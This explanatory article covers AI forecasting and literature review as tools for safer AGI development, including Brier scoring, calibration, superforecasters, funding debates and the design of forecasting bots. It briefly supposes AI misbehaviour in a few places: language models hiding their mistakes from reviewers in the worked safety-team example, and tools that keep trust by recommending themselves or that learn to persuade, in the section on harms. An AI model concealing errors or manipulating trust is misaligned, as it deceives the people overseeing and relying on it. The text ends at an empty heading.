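# Using AI to Automate Forecasting, Literature Review and Research for Safe AGI Development

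## What are AI forecasting and AI literature review, and how are forecasts scored?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Several companies are trying to build one. Some researchers propose using existing AI systems to make AGI development safer, by forecasting what is coming and reviewing the scientific literature faster than people can. AI forecasting here means using an AI system to estimate the probability of future events, and AI literature review means using one to find, read and combine published studies.

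AI forecasting and AI literature review both depend on language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. An AI forecaster is a language model that gives probabilities for future events, either alone or inside a larger program that developers call a scaffold. The scaffold runs the model's searches, collects repeated forecasts and makes the final adjustments. Meteorologists have long used computers to forecast, but with programs that do nothing else. AI forecasters, as the Hindustan Times explained in September 2026, go through news reports and data as a person would, only faster and more widely, and they can write out the reasoning behind a probability.

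In a literature review, researchers gather what earlier studies found on a question, weigh the findings against one another and identify what nobody has tested yet. They do this partly to avoid repeating finished work. Decision-makers read reviews because any single study may be a fluke. A systematic review is the strict form, in which reviewers follow a fixed protocol for finding, selecting and combining all the relevant studies, so that someone else can repeat and check the process.

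### What counts as a forecast

In judgmental forecasting, a person reads about a question, thinks it over and writes down a probability. People do this when no good statistical model exists. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, give the example of an intelligence analyst trying to predict the spillover from the Syrian civil war. A psychiatrist can compare one patient with thousands of others, but the analyst has only a handful of loosely similar wars for comparison.

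To check that probability, forecasters need a precise question, a date by which it will have an answer, and a scoring rule. A question's resolution is the point at which its outcome is known. One question from 2011 was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012, by resigning, losing a vote or any other route. Anyone could check the answer by that date.

A forecast's numerical probability matters as much as its date, because people can interpret the same words differently. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff thought the planned invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had roughly a 30% chance of success, and their report told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". The report's author later said he had expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy allegedly thought it meant better odds, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk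 Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019).

Much of what researchers know about judgmental forecasting comes from a tournament that IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for hundreds of world events. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers online and won every year.

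### The Brier score

IARPA judged the groups by the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 and which remains the usual measure. For a yes-or-no question, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, define it as

(f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Take ten forecasts of 80%, and suppose eight of the events happen. The average is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. Someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is the mark of a forecaster who has contributed nothing.

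Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose someone believes an event is 80% likely. If they report 80%, they can expect a score of 0.16. If they report 100% to look bold, they can expect 0.20. In general a person who believes p and reports f expects

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

and this is smallest when f equals p. A simpler penalty, the plain distance between f and o, lacks this property: the same person would expect 0.32 for an honest 80% and 0.20 for a false 100%, and would do well to exaggerate.

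Older papers use Brier's original formula, which also counts the squared error on "no". For a yes-or-no question, its scores run from 0 to 2 and are exactly twice those from the newer formula. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) uses the original, so a 90% forecast scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, compared with 0.01 and 0.81 under the newer formula. A score of 0.25 in that paper is good, but under the newer formula it is what a 50% forecast always gets.

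A single question is very weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. In September 2011 the tournament asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The project's best forecasters started at about 20%, the rate at which such clashes had occurred in past four-month periods, and lowered their estimates over the following weeks. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Teams whose members had taken a short course in probability averaged 1.44 on that question (0.72 on the newer scale), worse than the 1.31 average of untrained people working alone. But over the 199 questions of the first two years, the training clearly helped.

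Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Rain is harder to predict in Philadelphia than in Tucson because Philadelphia's weather varies more, so a forecaster in Tucson will score better without being more skilled. Average scores from different sets of questions are therefore not comparable. The Brier score also hardly separates forecasters who recognize a rare danger from those who dismiss it. If an event happens 2% of the time, a forecaster who always says 0% averages 0.02, which looks excellent, while one who correctly says 2% averages 0.0196.

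### Calibration, and why it is not enough

In the earlier example, eight of the ten events forecast at 80% happened, so the stated probability matched how often the events occurred. This match is called calibration, and the forecaster was perfectly calibrated on these ten questions.

The volunteers Mellers and colleagues studied were well calibrated overall, but their calibration was worst when they claimed to be certain. Forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the period a question was open were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for those made in the last fifth. The researchers attributed this to people who made a confident early forecast and then failed to revise it.

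But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still tell you almost nothing. Suppose the person who said 80% ten times had simply noticed that about eight in ten questions of this type resolve yes, and had never read a word about any of them. Their calibration would be just as good. They would have no idea which two events were going to fail. Here are five ways of answering the same ten questions, eight of which resolve yes:

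| Forecasts | Calibrated? | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on all ten | No | 0.25 |
| 100% on all ten | No | 0.20 |
| 80% on all ten | Yes | 0.16 |
| 100% on five that all happen, 60% on five of which three happen | Yes | 0.12 |
| 100% on the eight that happen, 0% on the two that do not | Yes | 0 |

The last three rows differ only in how well the forecaster sorts events that will happen from events that will not. Statisticians split the Brier score to show this:

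Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability

Variability depends only on the questions, and here it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The fourth forecaster has no calibration error and a sorting term of 0.04, so the score is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. "Resolution" in this formula means the sorting, not how a question resolves, so "discrimination" is a less confusing word.

*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a post by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compares two perfectly calibrated forecasters. One says 80% and is right 80% of the time. This forecaster would have scored 0.32 on the old scale, roughly the middle of the tournament. The other says 93% and is right 93% of the time, and would have scored 0.132, very close to the best people in the tournament.

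### Where superforecasters came from

After the tournament's first year, the Good Judgment Project put the most accurate 2% of its volunteers, 60 people, into five teams of 12 and called them superforecasters. Their scores did not slide back towards the average in the second year, as they would have been expected to if luck had produced the first-year results. On forecasts from the first week of a question, superforecasters averaged 0.25 on the old scale, against 0.40 for ordinary teams with probability training. In the last week, the figures were 0.07 and 0.16.

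Some of that gap came from superforecasters putting in more effort and having one another to argue with. They made 7.8 predictions per question on average, compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams. Roughly 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts, which draws on Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*.

The best-known measure of superforecasters' advantage is how much further ahead they can predict with the same skill. According to the Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters were as good at discrimination, or telling apart events that would and would not happen, 300 days ahead as regular forecasters were 60 days ahead. *Superforecasting* gives a smaller advantage in overall accuracy, with superforecasters 300 days ahead matching regular forecasters 100 days ahead. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters*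 (2021) reports that users of the company's public forecasting site had about the same average error just before questions resolved as superforecasters had 30 days before. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so its comparison deserves some caution, but all three comparisons favor superforecasters.

These results come from a limited range of questions, which matters for any comparison with AI. Most of the tournament questions were about geopolitics, and in the first two years they stayed open for about 100 days on average. Tetlock's earlier research on experts found that their accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead.

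### Crowds, markets and platforms

A simple way to beat most forecasters is to take the median of several forecasts. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 60%, 75% and 90%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16, 0.0625 and 0.01, which average 0.0775. The median forecast, 75%, scores 0.0625. One forecast was too low and another was higher, so the errors partly cancelled. The third person beat the median, but nobody could have identified that person in advance from a single question.

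The Brier score of the mean forecast is never worse than the average of the individual Brier scores, and the difference equals the variance of the forecasts. The median carries no such guarantee, but one extreme forecast moves it much less. Mellers and colleagues (2023) call means and medians hard to beat, "but not impossible", and attribute the benefit of averaging almost entirely to reduced noise. Averaging therefore cannot remove an error that all the forecasters share, such as one they all took from the same article.

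Averaging can also leave a crowd's forecast too close to 50%. When forecasters have different evidence that an event will happen, each may reasonably forecast 70%, but someone who had all the evidence would go higher. The Good Judgment Project corrected for this by moving the combined forecast away from 50%, for instance from 70% to 90%. Its superforecaster teams did not need the correction because their members had already shared what they knew.

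Prediction markets combine opinions through trading. A contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of $0.60 means traders put the chance at about 60%. A trader who thinks the chance is 75% expects to gain 15 cents per contract, so they buy, which pushes the price up. Kalshi and Polymarket are two of the larger markets. Users of forecasting platforms such as Metaculus enter probabilities instead of trading, and can revise them at any time. The site publishes a combined forecast and scores users when the questions resolve. Metaculus also runs tournaments and uses some of the top human forecasters, called Pro forecasters, as a benchmark for AI systems. The Good Judgment Project compared polls with markets and found that the best polls, with the best method of combining answers, often matched or beat the markets.

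### How the tasks connect

A safety team at an AI company might worry that language models hide their mistakes from the people who check their work. For its literature review, the team searches for every study that has tested for this, reads the 40 it finds, and discards those that used artificial set-ups. The behaviour appeared in 3 of the remaining 12. The team then forecasts the probability that a government testing institute will publish a confirmed case in a model on public sale within the next twelve months. It starts from the 3 in 12, allows for how few institutes look for the behaviour and how slowly they publish, and settles on 15%.

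A year later the forecast resolves, and its Brier score is 0.0225 if no such report appeared or 0.7225 if one did. The review isn't scored this way. If the search missed a dozen studies, or a summary reversed a finding, the 15% was a poor estimate from the beginning, but the team could still get a score of 0.0225.

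## How might AI forecasting and research tools make AGI development safer?

Better forecasts and reviews can make AGI development safer only if they reach people in time to change what they do. Most proposals for building these tools focus on having them ready early enough. The hardest objection to answer is that the people in charge may already know about the dangers and continue anyway.

### Building the protective tools first

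Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published several of these proposals. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argue that rapid AI progress is the largest source of existential risk today, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. They also argue that some uses of AI would reduce this risk, and that people can make those uses available sooner.

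AI tools that might make AGI development safer fall into three groups. Epistemic tools, such as AI forecasters and automatic fact-checkers, help people work out what is true and what is likely to happen. Coordination tools help rivals reach and keep agreements, for example by negotiating on their behalf or checking that everyone is following a treaty. Risk-targeted tools each address one danger. Some would screen for pandemic viruses, and others would automate alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend.

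Companies will eventually build most tools that make money, so Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't expect anyone to speed up an important one by decades. They think extra effort might speed up the most profitable tools by only weeks or a few months, and neglected ones by many months or even years. They think even a small gain could matter a great deal, because it could change the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose AI systems will be able to find serious flaws in power-grid software in 24 months, and a tool that repairs those flaws will be ready in 27. The grid would be exposed for three months, but finishing the repair tool four months sooner would close that gap.

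The idea of speeding up safer technologies relative to more dangerous ones is older than this proposal and goes by the name of differential technological development. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt apply it to AI and suggest several ways to speed up one use in particular:

- **Data.** A model that learns to do research from published papers sees few of the steps that led to them, so researchers could start saving their working notes and discussions. Good tests help too, because developers can train a system automatically on anything they can score.
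- **Scaffolds.** Developers can improve the program around an existing model. The next model may make that work obsolete, but the improvement could still come at a critical time.
- **Compute.** As AI systems do more of the research, whoever decides how to spend a company's computing power also decides which fields advance. Moving a budget could switch thousands of automated researchers from improving the next model to testing it.
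- **Adoption.** Some tools fail because the interface is poor or because nobody trusts them, and people can fix both without any advance in AI.

One group can do much of the work on these tools without others' agreement. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) contrasts this with trying to slow a technology down. An agreement not to build something fails if even one developer builds it, whereas a good forecasting tool needs only one willing developer. Slowing a technology down also antagonizes the people who want it, while few people object to a better forecasting tool.

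The argument that people can speed up the development of these tools is most convincing for data and tests. A small nonprofit can quickly publish a dataset, but it can't decide how Google spends its computing budget or make a government department use its software. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt nevertheless thought that around 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on such tools in 2025. Their essay gives reasons to expect a speed-up, but no example of anyone achieving one.

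### Better foresight for companies, governments and the public

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes some possible epistemic tools. In one, a user types a vague question, such as how good AI in the UK will be in two years. The system turns it into several precise questions, forecasts each one, and explains how the answers might differ from what the user had in mind. Another would simulate hundreds of ways a situation might develop, with language models playing the governments and companies involved and another model acting as referee. A third would analyze public information to suggest why a company or politician made a particular announcement.

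The forecasting tool should be the easiest to improve, because forecasting questions resolve and developers can score the answers. Nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and if the referee model has a consistent bias, every simulated version will share it. It is also unclear whether people should hand this work over at all. A reader with experience of scenario planning, commenting on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, pointed out that the main benefit often comes from getting the right people into a room to think about the future for a while, which they lose if a computer gives them four options.

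The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, has argued for giving forecasts to the public as well. Its paper *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) announced a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine and compared the potential benefits of such bots for public debate to those of Wikipedia. A news story about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, could include the bill's estimated chance of becoming law. Policymakers could get impartial probabilities for dangers that experts take seriously but the public has hardly heard of, such as China stealing the files that make up OpenAI's models. Phan and colleagues hoped that a neutral source would restrain people pushing extreme positions.

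An agreed probability would settle only part of most arguments, though. Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 could both accept a 40% chance of it passing and still disagree about whether it should. Phan and colleagues also acknowledged that people might trust the numbers too readily, that forecasting can lead people to neglect unlikely disasters, and that a forecast can help bring about the event it predicts. For example, if everyone trusted a forecast that one company would soon release a powerful model, its rivals might hurry to release theirs.

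Public forecasts have an advantage over those that companies buy privately. An executive who has staked their reputation on a plan may never ask a private tool whether it will fail, but will probably hear about a widely reported forecast that it will. Prediction markets are not a good source of these public forecasts. They make money from trading, so they favor questions that people enjoy betting on, and traders who explain their reasoning give away an advantage. AI forecasters could work on important questions that attract few traders, divide the research between many copies of a model, and show their sources.

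The nonprofit Ought made an earlier version of the argument for research tools. Machine learning improves fastest where developers have plenty of data and quick feedback. An advertising system learns within seconds whether someone clicked, but a person choosing a medical treatment or a line of research may wait years to find out whether an AI's advice was good. Ought argued that AI, left alone, would get better at grabbing attention and persuading people faster than it got better at helping them think. Ought wanted to break hard questions into small steps that a person could check. In a literature review, one step might copy the sample size from a paper and another might decide whether the study had a control group, and anyone can check both against the paper. Ought built Elicit, a tool for finding and summarizing studies, which became a separate company in 2023.

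### One decision, worked through

Many AI developers have published frontier safety policies that list the risks they intend to reduce, according to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025). A company with such a policy has to decide whether each model is safe enough to release.

Suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually good at hacking. It can release the model now or spend three months on a safeguard that blocks dangerous requests. The delay would cost $150 million, and a serious attack using the model would do $5 billion of damage. If the company counts all of that damage as its own loss, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of an attack by more than 3 percentage points, because 3% of $5 billion is $150 million.

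The company estimates an 8% chance of a serious attack over the next year if it releases the model now, and 4% if it adds the safeguard first. These are conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another event happens. It also needs the probability, r, that a rival will release an equally capable model with no safeguard during the three months. Attackers could then use the rival's model, and the delay would achieve nothing. So the delay lowers the risk by

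4 × (1 − r) percentage points

and this is more than 3 only if r is below 25%.

The 4% estimate of the remaining risk depends on what the team has read. The team has to review its own test results, reports of past attacks, and published studies of similar safeguards. Suppose it finds two studies in which the safeguard stopped about half of all attacks. A wider search then finds five more in which attackers usually got round it, so the team raises its estimate to 6%.

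| Chance of an attack with the safeguard | Chance that a rival releases (r) | Expected damage avoided by delaying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40% | $120 million | Release now |
| 4% | 15% | $170 million | Delay |
| 6% | 15% | $85 million | Release now, or find a better safeguard |

The company would delay if a better forecast put the chance of a rival release at 15% instead of 40%. If a better literature review then showed that the safeguard was weak, the company would decide against the delay, which would avoid at most $100 million of expected damage even if no rival released anything.

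Many improvements in forecasting would not change what the company does. If it had put r at 70% and a better forecaster put it at 40%, it would release the model either way. The *Request for Proposals* from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, gives the example of an election. When a candidate's chances rise from 45% to 60%, most people have no clear reason to do anything differently, even if the election matters a lot. Coefficient Giving therefore considered conditional forecasts more useful than plain ones in many cases. But conditional forecasts are harder to check, because the company can either release now or delay, and nobody can score the forecast for the option it didn't choose.

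### Would companies build these tools anyway?

AI companies already have good reasons to make their products accurate. Coefficient Giving expects them to stop research assistants from inventing papers and court cases, because customers notice. It is less confident that they will fix subtler faults, such as a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. Users often like being agreed with, so a company could lose money by fixing this.

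Forethought accepts that commercial progress will make some of this work redundant. Extra money for a popular tool may only replace what investors would have spent, and new models can make old methods obsolete, as deep learning did with earlier translation software. It advises choosing tools that markets neglect and preferring good datasets to scaffolds designed for one model.

Markets do seem to neglect some of these tools. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) spent about seven years making software for estimates under uncertainty, including Guesstimate and Squiggle. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, its founder announced that it would stop developing new software and that he was leaving for an AI safety job at Google DeepMind. He described the market as small and fundraising as difficult. But he also doubted that Squiggle was valuable enough to sell to large companies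 now that language models were so much better, so QURI's experience partly supports the opposite view that general AI products will replace specialized tools.

Philanthropic funding has been small and unreliable. Coefficient Giving planned to spend $8–10 million on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $1 million. It stopped taking applications in February 2026, and later that month announced it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer projects than planned. The fund closed on 30 March, although Coefficient Giving still makes some forecasting grants through other programs. In 2025 the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered people $25,000 to $50,000 to spend 12 weeks developing such tools. The foundation also supported Cotton-Barratt's work on the Forethought proposal. EA Funds, which makes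 grants on behalf of many donors, lists forecasting among the supporting fields for its new Transformative AI Fund.

Commercial investment in forecasting has gone to uses other than AGI safety. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Kalshi and Polymarket have each raised billions of dollars, and complains that this money has produced odds on every basketball player and on the price of bitcoin five minutes from now.

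### Could the tools make things worse?

Anything that makes AI more useful might also speed up AI progress in general, leaving less time to make it safe. Forethought thinks this risk depends on the tool. Automated negotiation has little to do with how companies improve their models, so a better negotiator should hardly affect the speed of progress. It could attract some investment, but it would also draw talented people away from other AI work. Research tools are a harder case, because a system that can read the literature and plan experiments for a safety team can do the same for the team building the next model. Forethought would weigh the benefit of having these tools earlier against the loss of preparation time, and it expects the result to vary.

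Coefficient Giving also considered this risk. It argued that its grants were fairly small, that they paid for specific applications rather than better underlying models, and that the tools should make models more truthful and easier to understand. But if $10 million is too little to speed up AI, it may also be too little to speed up AI forecasting, unless forecasting gets so little other funding that $10 million makes a large difference.

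People with bad intentions could use the tools too. A company that wanted to beat its rivals to market would find a forecast of their release dates as useful as the cautious company did. *Design sketches* warns that if forecasts keep improving with more computing power, the richest users will have the best forecasts and could use them to outmaneuver everyone else. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that coordination tools could help a small group take power, or help people make believable threats. Forethought recommends making strategic tools widely available. Its best guess is that they would do more good than harm, but it says people should revisit this judgment.

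Tools that everyone trusts could cause harm. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* considers a situation in which AI systems do most of the work of building these tools, so anyone with enough computing power can quickly have a powerful one. A mediocre tool might win people's trust early and keep it by recommending itself over its rivals. Another might be wrong in ways that nobody can detect. This second problem is worst in philosophical and other conceptual research, where people find it hard to tell a correct explanation from a satisfying one. If developers reward a model whenever readers find its explanation helpful, they may be training it to persuade. Forecasting is safer because people can eventually check forecasts against outcomes, although this helps little with forecasts that take decades to resolve. To limit misplaced trust, Forethought wants tools that outsiders can inspect.

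### Do decision-makers need better information?

*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* was written by a forecaster once ranked first on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The essay estimates that donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. It argues that the field built a tool before finding a problem for it to solve, and that donors have no clear example of a decision it improved, whereas animal welfare donors can point to hundreds of millions of hens no longer living in cages.

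In *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench test of AI forecasters, said the institute's work had informed AI companies' policies on when to add safeguards as models become more capable, but that most of the details were confidential. In a more modest public example, forecasts from one of the institute's tournaments helped to inspire a call for proposals on better AI benchmarks. The chief executive admitted that the effect of forecasting research had been "far from the dream", but expected AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper. Policy researchers could then ask exactly the question they cared about and include confidential documents. A commenter doubted that the institute had made a difference to the AI companies, which "probably behave the same regardless", and outsiders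 can't tell who is right without the details of the institute's work.

In the release example, the company counted the whole $5 billion of damage as its own loss, but real companies might expect to pay for only part of it and leave the rest to the victims. If the company expected to pay a tenth, the delay would save it at most $20 million and still cost $150 million. The commenter would then be right, because no forecast of the rival's plans could make the company delay. A better forecast of the damage might still matter to a regulator, an insurer or a court, any of which could make the company pay for more of it.

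But some companies may release early mainly because they expect their rivals to. Each would wait if it believed the others would too. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that AI forecasters with strong track records could help by giving rivals the same expectations. In the example, a forecast that r was 15% would be enough for the company to delay if its executives believed it. Forethought expects trust to be the main obstacle, because even a good tool needs somebody inside the organization willing to risk their reputation on it.

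## How does an AI system turn a question into a probability?

Executives will probably want to know how an AI system produced a forecast before they rely on it. Developers build different amounts of scaffolding around the language model, and three published designs show the range.

The simplest of the three systems is the baseline that Metaculus enters in its own tournaments for AI forecasters, or bots. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran 65 of these baseline bots, all with the same prompt (the written instructions a model receives) but most with different models. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) reports a longer process, as described by Cassi, a company that builds AI forecasters. The most elaborate of the three is AIA Forecaster, from the hedge fund Bridgewater. It uses agents, which are language models that can choose their own next step,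 such as another search. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports separate tests of many of the system's parts.

| | Metaculus baseline | Cassi | AIA Forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | One round of news search | Searches on sub-questions, minus old or irrelevant results | Each agent reads its results before choosing its next search |
| Forecasts | Five from one model | Several, from OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 | Ten, normally from o3 |
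| Combination | Simple aggregation | Another model reads the reasoning and makes a final forecast | A supervisor model investigates disagreements |
| Final adjustment | None | A second look if the market price is very different | A formula that moves the forecast away from 50% |

### From the question to the evidence

The company deciding whether to delay its hacking model needs r, the probability that a rival will, within three months, release an equally capable model with no safeguard. To get r from an AI forecaster, the company has to specify which rivals count, what test score makes a model "equally capable", and what qualifies as a safeguard.

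The forecaster starts from these resolution rules. Metaculus's prompt includes them in full, along with any fine print, and states that the event has not happened yet. According to Metaculus's (2026) synthesis of 11 of its own analyses, that reminder matters because bots sometimes mistake an open question for a settled one and submit a near-certain forecast. One bot maker wrote in *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers Spring 2026* that their worst miss, almost twice as large as their second worst, came from a question asking whether something would happen "before" a certain date. The prompt should have explained that such questions are about future events.

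GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 tournament, also opens the web page that will settle the question and takes a screenshot for a model to read. This helps with questions such as the average US gasoline price in April 2026, which Metaculus resolved from a single government website.

Next, the forecaster can split the question into sub-questions, as Cassi's system does before it writes search queries. For r, the sub-questions might be whether any rival will finish such a model within three months, and whether a rival that finished one would release it without a safeguard. If the answers are 50% and 40%, r is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. The second probability has to assume that the first event happened, because a rival that hurried to finish its model may also be more likely to skip the safeguard.

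A language model has little or no information about events after its training data ends, so it has to search for recent news. In the simpler method, the model writes a few queries in advance and receives all the results at once. An agent can instead use what it finds to choose its next search. For instance, if it reads that an AI company's new data center is late, it can look up whether the company's next model depends on that data center.

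Alur and colleagues compared these methods on 498 questions from ForecastBench. Without search, their system had a Brier score of 0.1230. With queries written in advance, it scored 0.1217 using one search provider and 0.1174 using another. Letting agents choose their own searches improved these scores to 0.1182 and 0.1140. The weakest search method was hardly better than no search, which may explain why Karger and colleagues earlier found that search didn't help.

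This was a backtest, a test on questions whose answers are already known, and search results can leak later information into such a test. But Alur and colleagues also tested the system on 64 market questions that were still open when it made its forecasts. It scored 0.10 with search. Without search it scored 0.36, which is worse than always saying 50%.

Most search results are useless, so the system has to filter them. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) split news articles into passages of a few hundred words. A model converted the question and each passage into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar numbers. The system then gave the forecaster the five passages whose numbers were closest to the question's, which improved accuracy by 9 to 18%, depending on the forecasting model. Adding more passages made little difference.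 To keep the articles from revealing the answer, the researchers used only those published at least a month before the question resolved. A live forecaster doesn't have this problem and should look for the newest reports.

A prediction market price can be as useful as many articles, because traders have already read them. On the ForecastBench questions that came from prediction platforms, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.116 (lower is better) with neither search nor the price. Showing it the price improved this to 0.103, but repeating the price would have scored 0.096. Search without the price did better, at 0.085, and search with the price scored 0.075. Cassi's system compares its forecast with the price, and if they are far apart, a model reviews the forecast. This improved its score by nearly 0.01. A question about a rival's safeguards probably has no market, so results that depend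 on prices may overstate how well a system would forecast the answer.

### From the evidence to a forecast

A forecaster usually starts with a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. If rivals matched a leading model within three months on 6 of the last 12 occasions, and 2 of 5 comparable releases had no real safeguard, the base rates are the 50% and 40% above. The forecaster then adjusts them for current news, such as the delayed data center.

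Metaculus prompts the model to write four things before it gives a probability: how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, a scenario that leads to no, and a scenario that leads to yes. Describing both outcomes should make the model less likely to just extend the story in the news. Metaculus also tells the model that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. In the spring 2026 tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved no. A forecaster who knew only this and always answered 33% would have had an average Brier score of about 0.22.

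Rewording the prompt doesn't reliably improve forecasts. Metaculus used an automated process to search for a better prompt. The new prompt's forecasts matched those of Metaculus users more closely than the original's did, but they were worse on live questions in fall 2025.

### Why one forecast is not enough

Suppose the company asks the same AI forecaster for r five times and gets 10%, 15%, 20%, 28% and 35%. The delay is worthwhile only if r is below 25%, so three of these forecasts favor delaying and two favor releasing now. Alur and colleagues found that individual forecasts were this unstable because a run might miss an important article or rely too heavily on the wrong base rate, and because models have some randomness.

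Combining several forecasts reduces this noise. On the ForecastBench questions, a single forecast from AIA Forecaster scored 0.1182 (lower is better), while the mean of ten scored 0.1140 and the median 0.1138. In a separate test on harder market questions, most of the gain came from the first five forecasts.

The gains run out because forecasts from one model tend to share mistakes. If each forecast's error has variance v, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of the mean of n forecasts has variance

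v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.7, averaging five forecasts reduces the error variance to 76% of a single forecast's and averaging ten reduces it to 73%, but no number of forecasts can reduce it below 70%. Getting below that limit requires forecasts whose errors are less alike. This is why Cassi's system combines two models, and why the maker of nostreambot, the best open-source bot in the spring 2026 tournament, included Grok, whose forecasts were less similar to the others'. The added forecasters also have to be good. When Metaculus combined the top bots from that tournament, the top two together beat the best one alone, and teams of up to ten did about equally well, but larger teams did worse.

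Alur and colleagues found that averaging the forecasts worked better than having another model choose among them. The mean scored 0.1140 (lower is better), while a model that had to pick the best of ten forecasts scored 0.1191. A model that could read all ten and write its own forecast scored 0.1168, because it gave too much weight to outliers. A supervisor that searches for more information did slightly better than the mean, scoring 0.1125. It looks for points on which the agents disagree, such as a base rate, searches for the answer, and then proposes a new forecast. The system uses this forecast only if the supervisor has high confidence in the change, and otherwise uses the mean.

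### Moving the forecast away from 50%

Averaged AI forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, as the Good Judgment Project's crowd forecasts were. Differences in evidence explain less of the problem for AI than they did for the crowds, because ten runs of one model read much of the same news, but there are two other reasons.

Averaging several runs of a model can give a forecast too close to 50% for two reasons. First, near 0% or 100%, an error in the odds changes the probability more if it is toward 50% than if it is away from it. Suppose the right forecast is 95%, which means odds of 19 to 1, and two runs get the odds wrong by a factor of four in opposite directions. The errors in the odds cancel, but the forecasts are 98.7% and 82.6%, and their mean is 90.7%. Second, language models hedge. Alur and colleagues found that when an event was about 85% likely, a model would often forecast about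 60%. They suspect that this comes from the stage of training in which developers reward models for answers people like.

Platt scaling corrects forecasts that are too cautious. It uses the logit of a probability, which is the natural logarithm of its odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

logit(p') = a·logit(p) + b

Here p is the original forecast and p' is the corrected one. A value of a above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, and b shifts them all towards yes or no. For example, a forecast of 80% has odds of 4 to 1 and a logit of 1.386. If a = 1.5 and b = 0, the corrected logit is 2.079, which means odds of 8 to 1, or about 89%. The same correction would lower the company's median forecast for r from 20% to about 11%.

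The correction helps only if the original forecasts were too cautious. Moving forecasts from 80% to 89% improves the Brier score only if those events happen more than about 84% of the time, which is halfway between the two forecasts. If they happen 80% of the time, the score gets worse. The correction also worsens the score when the original forecast is on the wrong side of 50%.

Developers therefore have to choose the value of a carefully, because one fitted to old questions may not suit new ones. Alur and colleagues used a fixed value from earlier theoretical work, √3 or about 1.73, which turns 80% into about 92%. It improved the score for the average of ten forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076, whereas a value they fitted to a different set of questions gave 0.1104. They also reported 0.1076 for the complete system, so it is unclear how much the supervisor adds once the forecasts are corrected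 this way. The best value for the median of a group of superforecasters was 1.72, so cautious language models can't be the only reason that combined forecasts need adjusting.

The correction improved Metaculus bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions in the first half of 2025. But Cassi doesn't use it, because it found that recent models were already well calibrated. If models have become less cautious, a correction that helped in 2025 could now make them overconfident.

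Some bot makers also limit how confident a forecast can be. Metaculus compares two forecasters by taking 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities each assigned to the outcome that occurred. A bot that gives an event a 99.9% chance gains about 3 points over one that gives it 97% if the event happens, but loses about 340 if it doesn't. One badly misread article can therefore cancel the gains from more than a hundred successful forecasts.

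### A forecast about the common cold

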